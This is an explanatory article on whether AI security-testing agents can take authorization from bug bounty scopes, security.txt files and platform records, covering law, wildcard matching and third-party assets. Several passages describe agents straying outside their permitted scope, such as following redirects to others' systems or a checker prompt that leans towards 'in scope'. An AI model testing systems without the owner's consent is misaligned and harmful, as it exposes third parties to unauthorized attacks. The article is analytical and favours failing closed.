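# Machine-readable bug bounty scope as permission for AI agents

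## What a bug bounty scope permits, and why a machine would need to read it

A vulnerability disclosure policy (VDP) is an organization's published rules for reporting security flaws in its systems, and often for testing those systems. A bug bounty program is a disclosure program that pays for valid reports. Both normally have a scope, which lists the assets (websites, apps, servers, devices) that are included or excluded and any limits on how outsiders may test them. Organizations wrote most of these texts for human researchers, but software built on language models now also reads them and picks its targets from them.

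The usual contents of a policy are fairly settled. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, guidance from a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, recommends a scope that is "as explicit as possible", along with contact details, expected response times and, if the organization chooses, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. Real policies are less complete. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of how AI vendors handle disclosure, looked for 15 kinds of element in 168 documents and found 1,011 elements, or about six per document. The average policy therefore lacks more than half of the 15 kinds.

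Many organizations run their programs through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts the program's page and handles reports. The text on that page tends to have two parts. The program policy explains in prose what to avoid, when to stop and what earns a reward. The scope list describes the assets in data fields, such as asset type, identifier and eligibility. An entry may be a single host or a wildcard such as *.example.com, which covers many hosts.

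A testing agent is software built on a language model that chooses and carries out security tests with little human direction. HackerOne calls such an agent a "hackbot". *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes agents that can already run an entire penetration test (a simulated attack to find a system's weaknesses), changing their plans as results come in. One of them, PentestAgent, has separate components for reconnaissance, search, planning and execution.

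The scope starts to matter during reconnaissance, when an agent looking for targets will find subdomains that nobody mentioned to it. A web server can also redirect the agent's request to another company's machine. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) warns that if the scope exists only as text in the agent's instructions, an agent that follows such a redirect has crossed a legal line, and people find out only when they read its report.

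### Authorization and the law

Suppose someone logs in to a web shop, changes the order number in the address bar from 1041 to 1042, and gets a stranger's invoice. A hired tester, a bounty hunter and a thief would all send the same request. Legally, they differ mostly in whether the shop's owner agreed to it.

In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, which carries criminal and civil penalties. The Supreme Court narrowed its criminal side in 2021, in *Van Buren v. United States*, and federal prosecutors then limited their practice to match, according to the law firm Kaufman & Canoles's *Department of Justice Updates Criminal Enforcement Policy for CFAA Violations*.

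The U.S. Department of Justice, in *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* (2022), directed prosecutors for the first time not to charge people for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, must work in a way designed to avoid harm, and must use what they learn primarily to make that class of device or service safer. Finding flaws to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the finder calls it research.

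The department also said it wants to bring cases in which the defendant either had no authorization, or was authorized to use one part of a computer, knew about the restriction, and went into another part anyway. Its example is a person who is allowed to use one email account but opens other users' mail. Breaking an access restriction in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. The department did not say in the announcement whether a bounty program's exclusion list is more like the email restriction or the terms of service, but a researcher who has read the list would have trouble claiming not to know about the restriction.

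A charging policy binds only prosecutors. Legal experts quoted by the security news site Krebs on Security cautioned that researchers cannot use it as a defense in court and that it does not protect them from civil suits.

British law ties permission more explicitly to a person and a kind of access. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence by making a computer do anything with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorised and the person knows it. Under section 17, access is unauthorised unless the person controls that access or has "consent to access by him of the kind in question" from someone who does. Consent for a researcher to test a login page by hand does not clearly cover the researcher's software scanning the site all night. But the wording also allows the reading that the software is just the researcher's tool, so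 consent to the researcher covers it.

The British government has promised a statutory defense for researchers. In May 2026 The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* reported, citing sources briefed on the plans, that the defense would cover only scanning internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, hold an accreditation held by around 300 people, and run the tests personally. The plans did not address whether a test by an AI agent could count as personal. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

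A safe harbor is an organization's promise to treat research that follows its rules as authorized and not to take legal action against the researcher. The code-hosting company GitHub uses typical wording. It considers research consistent with its policy to be "authorized" conduct under the CFAA and promises not to pursue civil or criminal action over accidental or good-faith violations. This fills part of the gap that the charging policy leaves, since the system's owner is the party most likely to sue.

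Researchers care about having a safe harbor. In interviews for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023), 16 bug hunters called programs without one risky, six would not consider such programs at all, and eight recalled legal action against hunters. Five did not find a safe harbor essential, and one reasoned that a company would still have to prove some damage.

### A legal promise on one site and a target list on another

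A reader may have to combine two documents to learn what a program permits. For example, CodeAI, the education nonprofit that operates code.org, has a disclosure policy on its website that covers all digital assets it owns, operates or maintains. The policy allows active testing only on targets listed as in scope in a separate "engagement brief" on Bugcrowd. Researchers may report a suspected flaw in an asset missing from the brief, but they need prior written authorization to actively test it.

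So the safe harbor is on one site and the list of assets it covers is on another. An agent that read only the policy page would find a promise of legal protection but no host names it applies to. The agent could find host names elsewhere, such as in CodeAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), which names six websites that CodeAI operates, including studio.code.org and hourofcode.com. These are services whose users must accept the terms, and they should not be treated as a list of targets, even though the list looks a lot like an asset list.

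CodeAI has also paused its paid program, which splits the instructions further. Researchers must now email new reports instead of submitting them through Bugcrowd, but the Bugcrowd brief still governs targets and testing rules. A copy of the policy from June 2026, only a few months earlier, directed reports to the Bugcrowd program. Software working from that copy would send its findings to a channel that no longer accepts new reports.

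In an undated notice to researchers, *Scope Clarification for Code.org*, Bugcrowd asked anyone who needed to test the live production environment to request it through its support team first. The current policy has a softer rule against testing production systems "where testing could cause disruption or data loss". A careful person can make that judgment, usually by knowing something about how websites break, but the rule contains no threshold that a program could check.

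GitHub also keeps its safe harbor in its documentation and its testing rules on a separate bounty site. In those rules, titled *Rules of Engagement*, GitHub tells researchers to test only sites they know it operates, because third parties run some subdomains of GitHub.com. These subdomains are third-party assets, meaning systems that appear under one organization's name but that someone else runs or owns. GitHub's promise about its own legal claims cannot bind those third parties. CodeAI states the same limit in its safe harbor, which applies only to claims under its control.

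### Four questions about one request

People say that an asset is "in scope" as though this settled the matter. An agent about to send a request needs answers to four separate questions:

1. Does the organization accept a report on this asset?
2. May outsiders test the asset?
3. May they use this particular activity on it?
4. May this actor do so unattended?

The distinction between reporting scope and testing permission is the easiest to overlook. *Machine-Readable Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policies* (Behring and Berg, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards, defines both terms. Reporting scope is the set of assets about which the publisher accepts reports. Testing permission requires the publisher to state explicitly that an activity may go ahead on a target, and all the conditions attached to that permission must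 be met.

One US government policy covers data leaks on systems that it does not permit researchers to test. The Technology Transformation Services (TTS), a federal technology office, does some of its work in public using outside companies' services. If non-public TTS data leaks onto one of those services, the leak is in scope and TTS wants to hear about it, but testing the service itself is out of scope.

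Permission also depends on the activity, because owners often allow one technique and forbid another on the same host. A 2020 directive from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, summarized in HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, requires every federal agency's policy to name the systems in scope and the types of testing allowed. It also forbids agencies to limit testing to vetted, registered parties or to US citizens. That partly settles who may test, but it concerns people's status and leaves open whether a person must carry out the tests.

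An invented shop's policy illustrates the differences. It reads in full: "We welcome reports about any system that carries our name. You may test shop.example.com. Send no more than two requests per second, and do not fuzz the checkout. If you see customer data, stop and email us." (Fuzzing means sending a program many generated or altered inputs to see what breaks.) A researcher starts a testing agent on the shop and leaves it running unattended overnight. The agent has three possible next steps. One involves help.example.com, a support site that carries the shop's name but that another company hosts.

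| | Slow scan of shop.example.com | Fuzzing its checkout | Slow scan of help.example.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report accepted? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asset open to testing? | Yes | Yes | No, the policy does not list it |
| Activity allowed? | Probably; a speed limit suggests that scanning is expected | No | No |
| Unattended? | No statement | No | No |

Every cell in the top row is a yes, but none of the three steps has clear permission. The slow scan comes closest. The shop never mentioned scanners, but its limit of two requests per second makes little sense for someone clicking by hand, which suggests it expected automated tools. It is unclear whether the owner would mind the researcher being asleep. The instruction to stop and email suggests that the owner pictured a person who would recognize customer data on sight, though an agent might recognize it too.

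The cautious way to handle such a gap is to fail closed, which means treating anything missing, unclear or not understood as not permitted. CodeAI's rule for assets missing from its brief already works this way, and TTS excludes any service it has not expressly listed. An agent that applied this principle to the last row of the table would stop entirely, as it would under any policy written without agents in mind. Some programs have begun to state their rules for automated testing, which makes a large difference to how much an agent that fails closed can do.

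### Two degrees of machine-readable

A text is machine-readable in a weak sense if a program can parse it, meaning split it reliably into labeled parts. One example is security.txt, a text file at a fixed web address that contains instructions for reporting security flaws but implies no permission to test for them. Its specification, the IETF's *A File Format to Aid in Security Vulnerability Disclosure* (RFC 9116), describes the format as "machine-parsable" and leaves other details of disclosure outside its scope. A program can extract an email address from the file's contact line without understanding security research.

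The stronger sense requires that a program can also evaluate what the text means, without guessing. The US federal definition, as reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), comes close. It requires that a computer can easily process the data without human intervention "while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". Much well-structured data fails that test. For example, any program can parse the field "in_scope: true", but the field may mean that the organization accepts reports on the asset, pays for them, or allows testing. Even if it means that testing is allowed, it doesn't specify whether that includes fuzzing. To determine what is permitted, a program also needs the activity, the limits, the expiry date, and a rule for what to conclude when one of these is missing.

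A current language model given CodeAI's policy could very likely explain that testing depends on the Bugcrowd brief. A machine-readable scope addresses the worry that the model might not give the same answer every time, over thousands of requests that nobody checks. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) says a model might interpret "*.example.com" differently from one call to the next. The paper proposes a component to replace the model in this role, so the remark deserves some caution.

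The paper's own example also shows that consistency helps little when the scope is unclear. Suppose the rules allow all subdomains of example.com except staging.example.com, and the agent discovers internal-staging.example.com. Read literally, the rules put the new host in scope, but the owner quite possibly meant to exclude every staging system. The component gives a probability of 0.55 that the host is in scope and passes the decision to a human. It would return 0.55 every time, but someone would still have to find out what the owner wanted.

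Behring and Berg argue that automated clients cannot evaluate human-readable policies consistently, so they want organizations to publish their testing rules as data with fixed meanings. They also say that a policy in their format does not prove who owns a system or establish legal authorization to test it. A program could evaluate every field correctly and still act without consent if the organization that published the policy had no right to give it.

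## security.txt and platform scope lists, 2017 to 2024

Before testing agents arrived in 2025, organizations had two common ways to publish machine-readable disclosure details. They could put a security.txt file on their own website or fill in the scope list on a bounty platform. The file helps researchers find someone to report to, and the list helps the platform sort incoming reports. Agents now read both to find out what they may test.

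### The fields of a security.txt file

Edwin Foudil and Yakov Shafranovich wrote the security.txt specification because researchers who found a flaw often could not find anyone to report it to. The proposal dates from 2017 and changed substantially over the next four years. Findlay and Abdou (2022), in *Characterizing the Adoption of Security.txt Files*, counted 13 drafts, numbered 00 to 12, and identified six versions that broke compatibility. The IETF published the final text, RFC 9116, in April 2022 as an informational document, which has a lower status than an internet standard.

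The invented shop from the previous section might publish the file below. A real file has one field per line, with a colon after the field's name, and starts every web link with the https prefix, which the table omits.

| Field | Value in the shop's file | What software can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | mailto:security@example.com | Send reports to this address |
| Expires | 2027-03-31T23:59:00Z | Do not use this file after 31 March 2027 |
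| Policy | shop.example.com/security-policy | The disclosure policy is on this page |
| Canonical | shop.example.com/.well-known/security.txt | The owner keeps the file at this address |
| Encryption | shop.example.com/pgp-key.txt | This key can encrypt a report |
| Preferred-Languages | en, fr | Write in English or French |

Contact and Expires are the only required fields in a security.txt file. Software can process both without any security analysis. It takes the first contact, because owners list contacts in order of preference, and compares the expiry date with today's date. The IETF recommends an expiry date less than a year away. A report sent to an outdated contact could reveal an unfixed flaw to the wrong people, so having no file may be better than having a stale one.

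The shop has to serve the file over an encrypted connection, from a folder named .well-known. A file fetched from shop.example.com applies only to that hostname, not to its parent domain, example.com, or to its own subdomains. An agent that moves on to help.example.com therefore has to look for another file there. This suits the shop, because another company hosts its support site and would probably want its own contact in that site's file.

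A security.txt file may also apply to the organization's products and services, but no field lists which ones. If a shop has a phone app, software can't tell from the file whether reports about the app should go to the contact address it gives.

The Canonical field in a security.txt file protects against copies. Software that fetched the file from an address not listed under Canonical should not trust its contents. But listing an address there is not enough to make the file apply to that address. Otherwise, anyone could write a file that lists a bank's address and collect reports about the bank's flaws.

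The IETF also recommends that owners sign the file with OpenPGP, a widely used format for encryption and digital signatures. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact text. The researcher still has to find out whose key it is, and it may not be the key listed under Encryption. An intruder who controls the website can replace the file and any key stored next to it, so the IETF suggests checking older copies of the file as well.

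### Permission under section 5.5

In section 5.5 of the specification, the IETF tells researchers not to assume that the presence or absence of a security.txt file grants or denies permission to test. Without this rule, a researcher might take a file as an invitation to test the site. An organization might also believe that publishing no file forbids testing, and then push back against someone who reports a flaw.

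Permission may instead be in the policy that the file links to, or in a new field. None of the eight original fields is for permission. Anyone can propose another to IANA, the body that keeps the internet's registries of names and numbers, and an expert then reviews the proposal. (Behring and Berg's 2026 draft proposes one called CVD-Policy.)

A new field would take time to have any effect, because software must ignore fields it does not support. An older agent would skip the field whether it allowed or forbade testing. Missing a prohibition does no harm if the agent tests only with explicit permission, but an agent that tests unless someone objects would test anyway.

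A related convention puts the contact, policy link and expiry date in a domain's DNS records (the internet's address book) instead of a file. Publishing these records, like publishing the file, does not authorize anyone to test.

An agent that has read the shop's security.txt file knows where to send a report and where to find the policy, but not whether it may run its slow scan. To check that, it has to follow the link to the policy. Poteat and Li (2021), in *Who You Gonna Call?*, looked at pages behind such links and found them hard to assess automatically because organizations had written them for people.

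Three policies linked from the Policy field of security.txt files differ a lot. The policy for login.gov, a US government website, lists the systems that researchers may evaluate and the types of research permitted. Walmart's policy supports disclosure without the threat of legal action for people who comply, and lists actions that would break the rules. Wordfence, which makes a security plugin for WordPress sites, explains how to contact its team and what happens after a report. An agent that took a filled-in Policy field as a sign that testing was welcome would have been guessing, at least in Wordfence's case.

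### How many sites have a usable file

For the same study, Poteat and Li checked the 100,000 highest-ranked websites on Alexa's list of popular sites for a security.txt file every seven days from January 2020 to April 2021, with one gap of about six weeks. Higher-ranked sites were more likely to have one. The share was mostly 11 to 16 percent among the top 100 sites, 8 to 10 percent among the top 1,000, and about 1 percent among all 100,000.

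Over the whole period, the study found 7,506 domains with a security.txt file. Many domains belonging to the same company or hosting service had identical files, so there were only 2,192 distinct texts. The most common text appeared on 2,025 domains.

Only 128 domains, or 1.7 percent, gave an expiry date, although the draft current in 2021 required one. Findlay and Abdou note that the date was optional up to draft 09, so some of the files were probably correct when their owners wrote them. But owners rarely updated their files, and only 14.4 percent of the domains changed theirs during Poteat and Li's study.

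About 53 percent of the domains had a Policy field, but that share depends heavily on large groups of domains with identical files. Among the 2,192 distinct files, 31 percent had the field, and it was empty in 27 percent of those. An agent would therefore find a policy link in roughly 500 distinct files, or fewer than a quarter.

About 12 percent of the domains also had a field that the specification does not define, called OpenBugBounty, with a link to a reporting platform of that name. Most domains without the required Contact field had this one instead. A person reading the file would see where to report, but software that followed the specification would ignore the unknown field and find no contact.

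Signed files were rare. Poteat and Li found them on 185 domains and could verify the signatures for 125. In the other cases, they often could not fetch a usable key, or the signature was malformed.

In December 2021, Findlay and Abdou checked the top million domains on Tranco, a list that combines several popularity rankings, and found security.txt files on about 0.49 percent. Their sample was ten times as large as the earlier one and contained many more minor sites, so the lower figure doesn't show that adoption was falling. Most of the files followed outdated drafts, some more than three years old, and many had misspelled field names or fields that had never been valid.

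Adoption has grown since the final specification came out. URIports' *Follow-Up on Security.txt Adoption* (2025) counted 12,510 security.txt files among the top million domains, or 1.25 percent, up from 6,816 in April 2024. URIports has a commercial interest in finding errors in these files because it monitors websites for them, but its results resemble those of the academic studies. Only 44 percent of the files met the specification, while 45 percent had no expiry date and another 13 percent had already expired. The Canonical address did not match in 26 percent of cases.

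These percentages are not quite consistent. If 45 percent of all files lack a date and 13 percent are out of date, at most 42 percent can be complete and current. URIports may count some expired files as compliant or have calculated the percentages from different totals. Either way, it counted only about 5,500 domains out of the million with a compliant file.

The newest count is from August 2026, when famesystems' *Only 1.8 Percent* (2026) reported that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security had found a security.txt file on 1.8 percent of German websites. The figure is secondhand and covers only one country, so it doesn't show how much the worldwide share has changed since 2025.

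Large companies are far more likely than the average website to have a security.txt file. *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities* (2026) found that among the 40 companies in Germany's DAX stock index, the number with a file rose from 10 in 2023 to 35 in 2025. The study may have contributed to the increase by drawing the companies' attention to the subject. Of the 20 companies that had neither a file nor a disclosure program in 2023, seven had a file but still no program by 2025, so researchers can contact them but have no program rules to consult.

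Adoption is lower in other groups. *Most IT companies fail to serve security.txt for RFC 9116 in 2025* (2025) checked 50 companies that use the libexpat software library in their hardware and found that 39 had no file. *The Coverage Gap* (2026), a study of Chile's disclosure rules, puts typical adoption outside the technology sector between the low single digits and the low double digits. An agent will therefore find no file on most websites, and under section 5.5 it cannot infer anything about permission from the file's absence.

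### Standard wording for policies

Permission depends on the policy, so a standard policy would help an agent more than a standard contact file. disclose.io, an open-source project, offers policy templates that mainly standardize the safe harbor.

The templates do less to standardize scope. They ask researchers to test only in-scope systems and to respect out-of-scope systems and activities, but each organization supplies and words its own list. If many organizations used the same template, software could recognize the same safe harbor on every page but would still have to interpret each organization's scope separately.

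CISA's Binding Operational Directive 20-01, issued in 2020, required US federal agencies to publish policies naming the systems and types of testing covered. Agencies had to include at least one internet-accessible system at publication and all such systems within two years. CISA's policy template excludes any service the agency has not expressly listed.

The directive therefore makes agencies address two of the four questions from the previous section: whether outsiders may test an asset and which activities they may perform. It also puts the policy at a fixed path on each agency's main website, where software can easily find it. But the policy is an ordinary web page, and CISA did not prescribe data fields for it. An agency can bring every system it runs into scope in one sentence, which gives researchers broad permission but leaves an AI agent to work out which systems those are.

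### A HackerOne scope record

Bounty platforms keep scope in data fields. A researcher with a HackerOne account can request a program's scope list through the company's API, an interface that lets software fetch data. HackerOne's *Hacker Resources* shows the reply, which has one record per asset in JSON, a text format for structured data.

Suppose the invented shop enters shop.example.com, which outsiders may test, and help.example.com, about which it only accepts reports. The records might look like this, with some fields left out:

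| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| `asset_type` | Domain | Domain |
| `asset_identifier` | shop.example.com | help.example.com |
| `eligible_for_submission` | true | true |
| `eligible_for_bounty` | true | false |
| `max_severity` | critical | medium |
| `instruction` | Two requests per second at most. Do not fuzz the checkout. | Another company hosts this site. Report problems you notice, but do not test it. |

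In a scope list, an entry's asset type determines how to read its identifier. HackerOne's *Asset Types* lists domains, web addresses, wildcards, ranges of IP addresses, mobile apps, source code, hardware, AI models and several others. Some identifiers are precise enough for software to use directly, such as HackerOne's example range 172.200.0.0/16, which covers exactly 65,536 IP addresses. Others are only labels. HackerOne's example for an AI model, "LLM-06-12-2023", contains no address to connect to.

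HackerOne does not validate identifiers for source code, executables, hardware or "Other" assets, so organizations can use their own naming conventions. A wildcard has a recognizable form but does not always show which hosts the organization meant to include.

The **eligibility for submission** field records whether an organization wants hackers to submit reports about an asset, according to HackerOne's *Defining Scope*. If the organization answers no, researchers see a red warning and cannot submit a report for that asset. People tend to read the field as "in scope", but it covers reports rather than permission to test. In the shop's records it is true for both hosts, although the shop permits testing on only one.

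A scope entry can reasonably be read as an invitation to test, since the same help page describes a scope as the assets "you want hackers to hack on". Most entries probably do list systems that the organization wanted people to test. But an organization that welcomes reports about a system it cannot let anyone test has no separate field for saying so, and has to explain this in prose, as the shop did.

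The list can also include excluded assets, with this field set to false. Software that collected every identifier and ignored the field would pick up systems the organization did not want reports about.

The "eligibility for bounty" field shows whether the organization intends to pay for reports about an asset. A researcher who works for money might skip an asset marked "false", but it may still be open to testing, so an agent should not treat that value as a prohibition.

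An asset's maximum severity is a cap on the rating of reports about it. HackerOne's *Hacker Reference* defines it as the maximum severity "allowed" on the asset, which a careless reader could mistake for a limit on how damaging a test may be. The organization indicates how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the asset matter, and HackerOne calculates the cap from these settings. A static marketing page, for example, may be so unimportant that any flaw in it is rated below critical, whatever method the researcher used.

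The **instruction** field holds free text or is empty. In the shop's records, it contains every restriction on testing, including the speed limit, the ban on fuzzing the checkout and the statement that help.example.com is off limits. An agent built on a language model can read these sentences, which older software could not do, but it has to interpret them itself. For example, the limit of two requests per second might apply to each researcher, or to all the agents that one researcher runs at the same time.

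Each HackerOne scope record has creation and last-update dates but no expiry date. A security.txt file, which only provides contact details, must have one. An agent with a saved copy of a record can tell how old it is but not how long it stays valid, so the only safe course is to fetch the record again before testing.

HackerOne stores the rules for a program as a whole in a single text field called `policy`. It also has true-or-false fields for whether the program has an "open scope" and whether it has adopted HackerOne's standard safe harbor, plus a field for whether it is accepting reports. An agent can quickly check for the safe harbor, but it has to read the whole policy to learn which conduct the safe harbor covers. No program or asset field covers permitted techniques, request rates or unattended software. Some paid programs leave the scope list empty, so an agent has to rely on the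 policy text alone.

### Other platforms and merged lists

Researchers who follow many programs often want a single list of targets, and volunteers have built several. The developer arkadiyt publishes *bounty-targets-data*, which collects scopes from six platforms, including HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti and YesWeHack, and checks for changes every hour. Another developer, rix4uni, offers *scope*, a search tool and dataset that covers those four platforms and updates every ten minutes.

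A sample record in *scope* covers the music service TIDAL's program on Bugcrowd. At the program level, safe harbor is set to "full" and the maximum payout is 5,000. The record puts in-scope targets in one list and exclusions in another, whereas HackerOne marks each asset with eligibility fields. Each TIDAL asset has a type, a target, a web address, a name and an IP address, but no instruction field.

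TIDAL's first asset lists the single website tidal.com as its target but has the wildcard `*.tidal.com` as its name. An agent that read the target field would treat one website as in scope, while an agent that read the name field would include all of TIDAL's subdomains. The exclusions, developer.tidal.com and embed.tidal.com, suggest that TIDAL meant the wildcard, since there would be little reason to exclude hosts that were never included. A person would probably notice this, but software written to read only the target field would not.

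Another entry covers official TIDAL clients, "e.g. Sonos integration, Tesla integration, etc." Although the entry is in a data field, software cannot turn "etc." into a list of products. It is also unclear whether researchers may test only TIDAL's part of these integrations or also the parts that Sonos and Tesla run.

The second record, for Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, is even simpler. It lists only a target and a type for each asset, and the type is always "other". The scope includes `*.gov.sg` and "Domains where GovTech is the registrar". To apply the second entry, an agent would have to look up the registrar of each domain it found. The record has no field for safe harbor or instructions and no link to the program's page, so an agent would have to search elsewhere for the prose rules.

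*scope* provides a pair of text files for each of HackerOne, Bugcrowd, Intigriti and YesWeHack. One file lists the targets in scope and the other lists those out of scope. The dataset also lists GitHub repositories separately, and it combines the platforms' entries into one large file of targets and one of exclusions. These combined files are easy to search because they keep only asset names, the only thing all four platforms have in common.

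A plain list of domains would reduce the shop's two records to one line each, shop.example.com and help.example.com, and both hosts would appear equally open to testing. The list would omit the speed limit and the instruction not to test the support site. It would still be accurate, because the shop accepts reports about both hosts. arkadiyt describes the data as domains "eligible for bug bounty reports", which is accurate but does not cover testing.

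The lists also separate wildcards from their exclusions. arkadiyt warns that a program might include `*.example.com` but exclude one of its subdomains, and advises users to check the program's rules before submitting reports. This may be enough for human researchers, who usually read the program's page before they begin. An agent could follow the advice and still test an excluded host if it scanned targets directly from the list and checked the rules only when it had something to report.

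Agents can avoid much of this loss. The raw files for each platform in bounty-targets-data can keep fields that the plain lists omit, and an agent can use a merged list to find programs, then fetch the current record and policy from the platform. Agents that skip this step also risk working from old data. One copy of bounty-targets-data on GitHub shows a last change date of 18 March 2022, and its plain lists of domains have no expiry date to stop software from using them.

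Some scope rules stop making sense when copied. GovTech's list of exclusions has a single entry, "All domains or subdomains not listed in the above list of 'Scopes'". On the program's own page, this rule is clear and cautious, and it follows the same principle as failing closed. In the data, however, it occupies a field meant for the name of a target. Software that checks host names against that field will never find a match, so it will treat GovTech as excluding nothing. If the entry is copied into a combined file of exclusions, "the above list" will refer to systems that other organizations have put off limits.

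## Wildcards, third-party systems and other unclear entries

An agent with a current, complete scope list may still be unable to tell whether the list includes a particular host. Suppose a company unrelated to the shop in the earlier examples publishes two entries: `*.example.com` is in scope and `pay.example.com` is out of scope. While looking for targets, an agent finds six hosts.

| Host | In scope? | What decides it |
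|---|---|---|
| api.example.com | Yes | The text of the wildcard |
| notexample.com | No | The text: this is a different domain, which a stranger may own |
| example.com | Unclear | Whether the wildcard includes the bare domain |
| a.b.example.com | Probably | Whether the wildcard reaches more than one level down |
| v2.pay.example.com | Unclear | Whether excluding a host also excludes the names beneath it |
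| shop.example.com | The name is, but the system may not be | Who runs the hosted shop service that the name points to |

Only api.example.com and notexample.com have answers that follow from the text alone.

### How simple matching code goes wrong

A programmer might accept every host ending in "example.com", but that rule also accepts notexample.com. Requiring ".example.com" instead excludes notexample.com but also rejects example.com, so the programmer has chosen a convention for bare domains, perhaps without noticing.

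Regular expressions, a common notation for text patterns, can match names that the scope was not meant to include. An unescaped dot in a regular expression stands for any character, so the pattern `.*.example.com` accepts notexample.com, with the "t" in place of the dot. If the code searches for the pattern anywhere in a name, it also accepts api.example.com.example.net, which the owner of example.net can create.

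Mistakes with exclusions are worse, because they send the agent to systems the company has put off limits. Code that blocks only hosts matching the exact text "pay.example.com" lets v2.pay.example.com through. PAY.example.com may also get through, because a plain text comparison is case-sensitive, though DNS treats it as the same name as pay.example.com.

Sometimes the list itself contains a mistake, as in TIDAL's record in *scope*, where the entry `*tidalhi.fi` has no dot after the asterisk. Read literally, the entry covers every domain whose name ends in `tidalhi.fi`, whoever owns it. TIDAL presumably meant tidalhi.fi and its subdomains.

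*Wildcard Domains For Bug Bounties*, by the bounty hunter darkmage, describes a private program that added many entries of the form `*target.com`. To find hosts, darkmage's script puts each word from a list directly in front of "target.com". With example.com, the word "not" would produce notexample.com. The program may own a family of such domains, which would explain the pattern, but the script cannot determine which domains belong to the program.

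### What platforms mean by an asterisk

Bugcrowd tells researchers that `*.example.com` puts any subdomain of example.com in scope, including unlisted ones such as staging-2019.example.com. This also covers nested subdomains such as a.b.example.com. Bugcrowd gives example.com by itself as an example of a separate "limited" scope, so a company that wants both the bare domain and its subdomains tested should probably list both.

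Intigriti has a more explicit rule. Anderson's *In-scope or out-of-scope?* defines the asterisk as "none, one or more (without limit) subdomains". On the natural reading, *.example.com covers both example.com and a.b.example.com. Any domain missing from the in-scope section is automatically out of scope, and when two entries apply to the same host, the more specific one takes precedence.

HackerOne describes a wildcard only as a way to specify multiple domains or subdomains. It doesn't say whether a wildcard covers the bare domain or how many levels of subdomain it matches. One of its examples is `www.amazon.*`. A reader will think of Amazon's sites in different countries, but a literal matcher would accept any ending, including domains Amazon has never registered.

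HackerOne's *Scope Best Practices* advises organizations not to use one wildcard for different domains, and to keep a blog separate from a secure site. Following this advice would remove much of the problem, although an organization with hundreds of subdomains may not have a complete list of them.

Testing tools add their own conventions. CodeWall's *Scope Configuration*, documentation for a commercial AI testing agent, defines `*.example.com` as the host and all its subdomains, and gives exclusions priority over inclusions. *Scope Compliance Auditor*, an undated prompt telling a language model to check proposed testing tasks, defines the wildcard the same way but gives inclusions priority. Under that rule, the wildcard would put pay.example.com in scope, and the company's only exclusion would have no effect.

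The prompt also instructs the model to accept a name that differs by one or two characters from an allowed domain as a typing error. The stated reason is that language models often misspell domains when they write tasks. This rule excludes notexample.com, which is three characters longer than example.com, but the model could accept myexample.com, which is only two characters longer. The prompt also instructs the model to lean towards "in scope" when it is uncertain, which is the opposite of failing closed.

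These choices make some sense in a penetration test that a client has ordered, where wrongly blocked tasks leave parts of the client's system untested. They would be dangerous in an agent that works through public bounty programs, because the owner of myexample.com has not ordered a test.

Other parts of the internet industry use narrower wildcards. In Akamai's *Validation scope*, which concerns proof of control over a domain, a wildcard covers one level of subdomains but not the bare domain. A programmer used to that convention would treat both example.com and a.b.example.com as outside `*.example.com`.

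| Convention | example.com | a.b.example.com | If an inclusion and an exclusion both match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugcrowd | Probably not | Yes | No rule given with the definition |
| Intigriti, per Anderson | Yes | Yes | The more specific entry wins |
| HackerOne | No rule given with the definition | No rule given with the definition | No rule given with the definition |
| CodeWall | Yes | Yes | The exclusion wins |
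| *Scope Compliance Auditor* | Yes | Yes | The inclusion wins |
| Akamai (proof of control) | No | No | Does not arise |

A data format can avoid the question. AWS's *DomainScope*, part of Amazon's service for website certificates, has three separate on-off settings for the exact domain, its subdomains and wildcards. (Behring and Berg's draft for testing permission takes the stricter course of matching exact hosts.)

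None of these definitions settles whether `v2.pay.example.com` is in scope. Intigriti's rule favors the more specific entry, but that helps only if the entry for `pay.example.com` also covers its subdomains.

GitHub's *Scope* page puts every subdomain of github.com in scope except for 18 entries. It excludes both `resources.github.com` and `*.resources.github.com`, and does the same for two other names. The extra wildcards would be redundant if excluding a host also excluded everything under it, so GitHub seems to treat an excluded name as a single host.

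But GitHub excludes `shop.github.com` and `blog.github.com` without adding a wildcard. By the same logic, an invented host such as `v2.shop.github.com` would be open to testing, which GitHub probably didn't intend. More likely, no such host existed when someone wrote the list. The invented company may have written only `pay.example.com` for the same reason. Testing `v2.pay.example.com` may disrupt real payments, while skipping it loses a possible bounty, so an agent should skip the host or have its operator ask.

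### Who runs the system behind a name

shop.example.com matches the wildcard under every convention in the table. The company, however, rents its shop from a hosting service. Its DNS records contain an alias that directs visitors for shop.example.com to the hosting service's machines. Visitors see only the company's name in the address bar. If an agent tested the shop, its requests would reach software that may serve thousands of other shops, and the owner of that software has not agreed to any tests.

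Barlow (2025), in *How should I scope third-party assets in my bug bounty program?*, warns Intigriti's customers that an asset under their brand or domain may not be theirs to test. To have a third-party asset tested, a company needs written authorization from the vendor. According to Bugcrowd's *Anatomy of a Bounty Brief* (2023), the most common exclusion is hosts that resolve to third-party services. HackerOne recommends listing such sites as out of scope so that organizations don't have to tell a researcher who has spent hours on one, "We do not own that property."

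All of this advice depends on the company remembering to write the exclusion. The invented company forgot.

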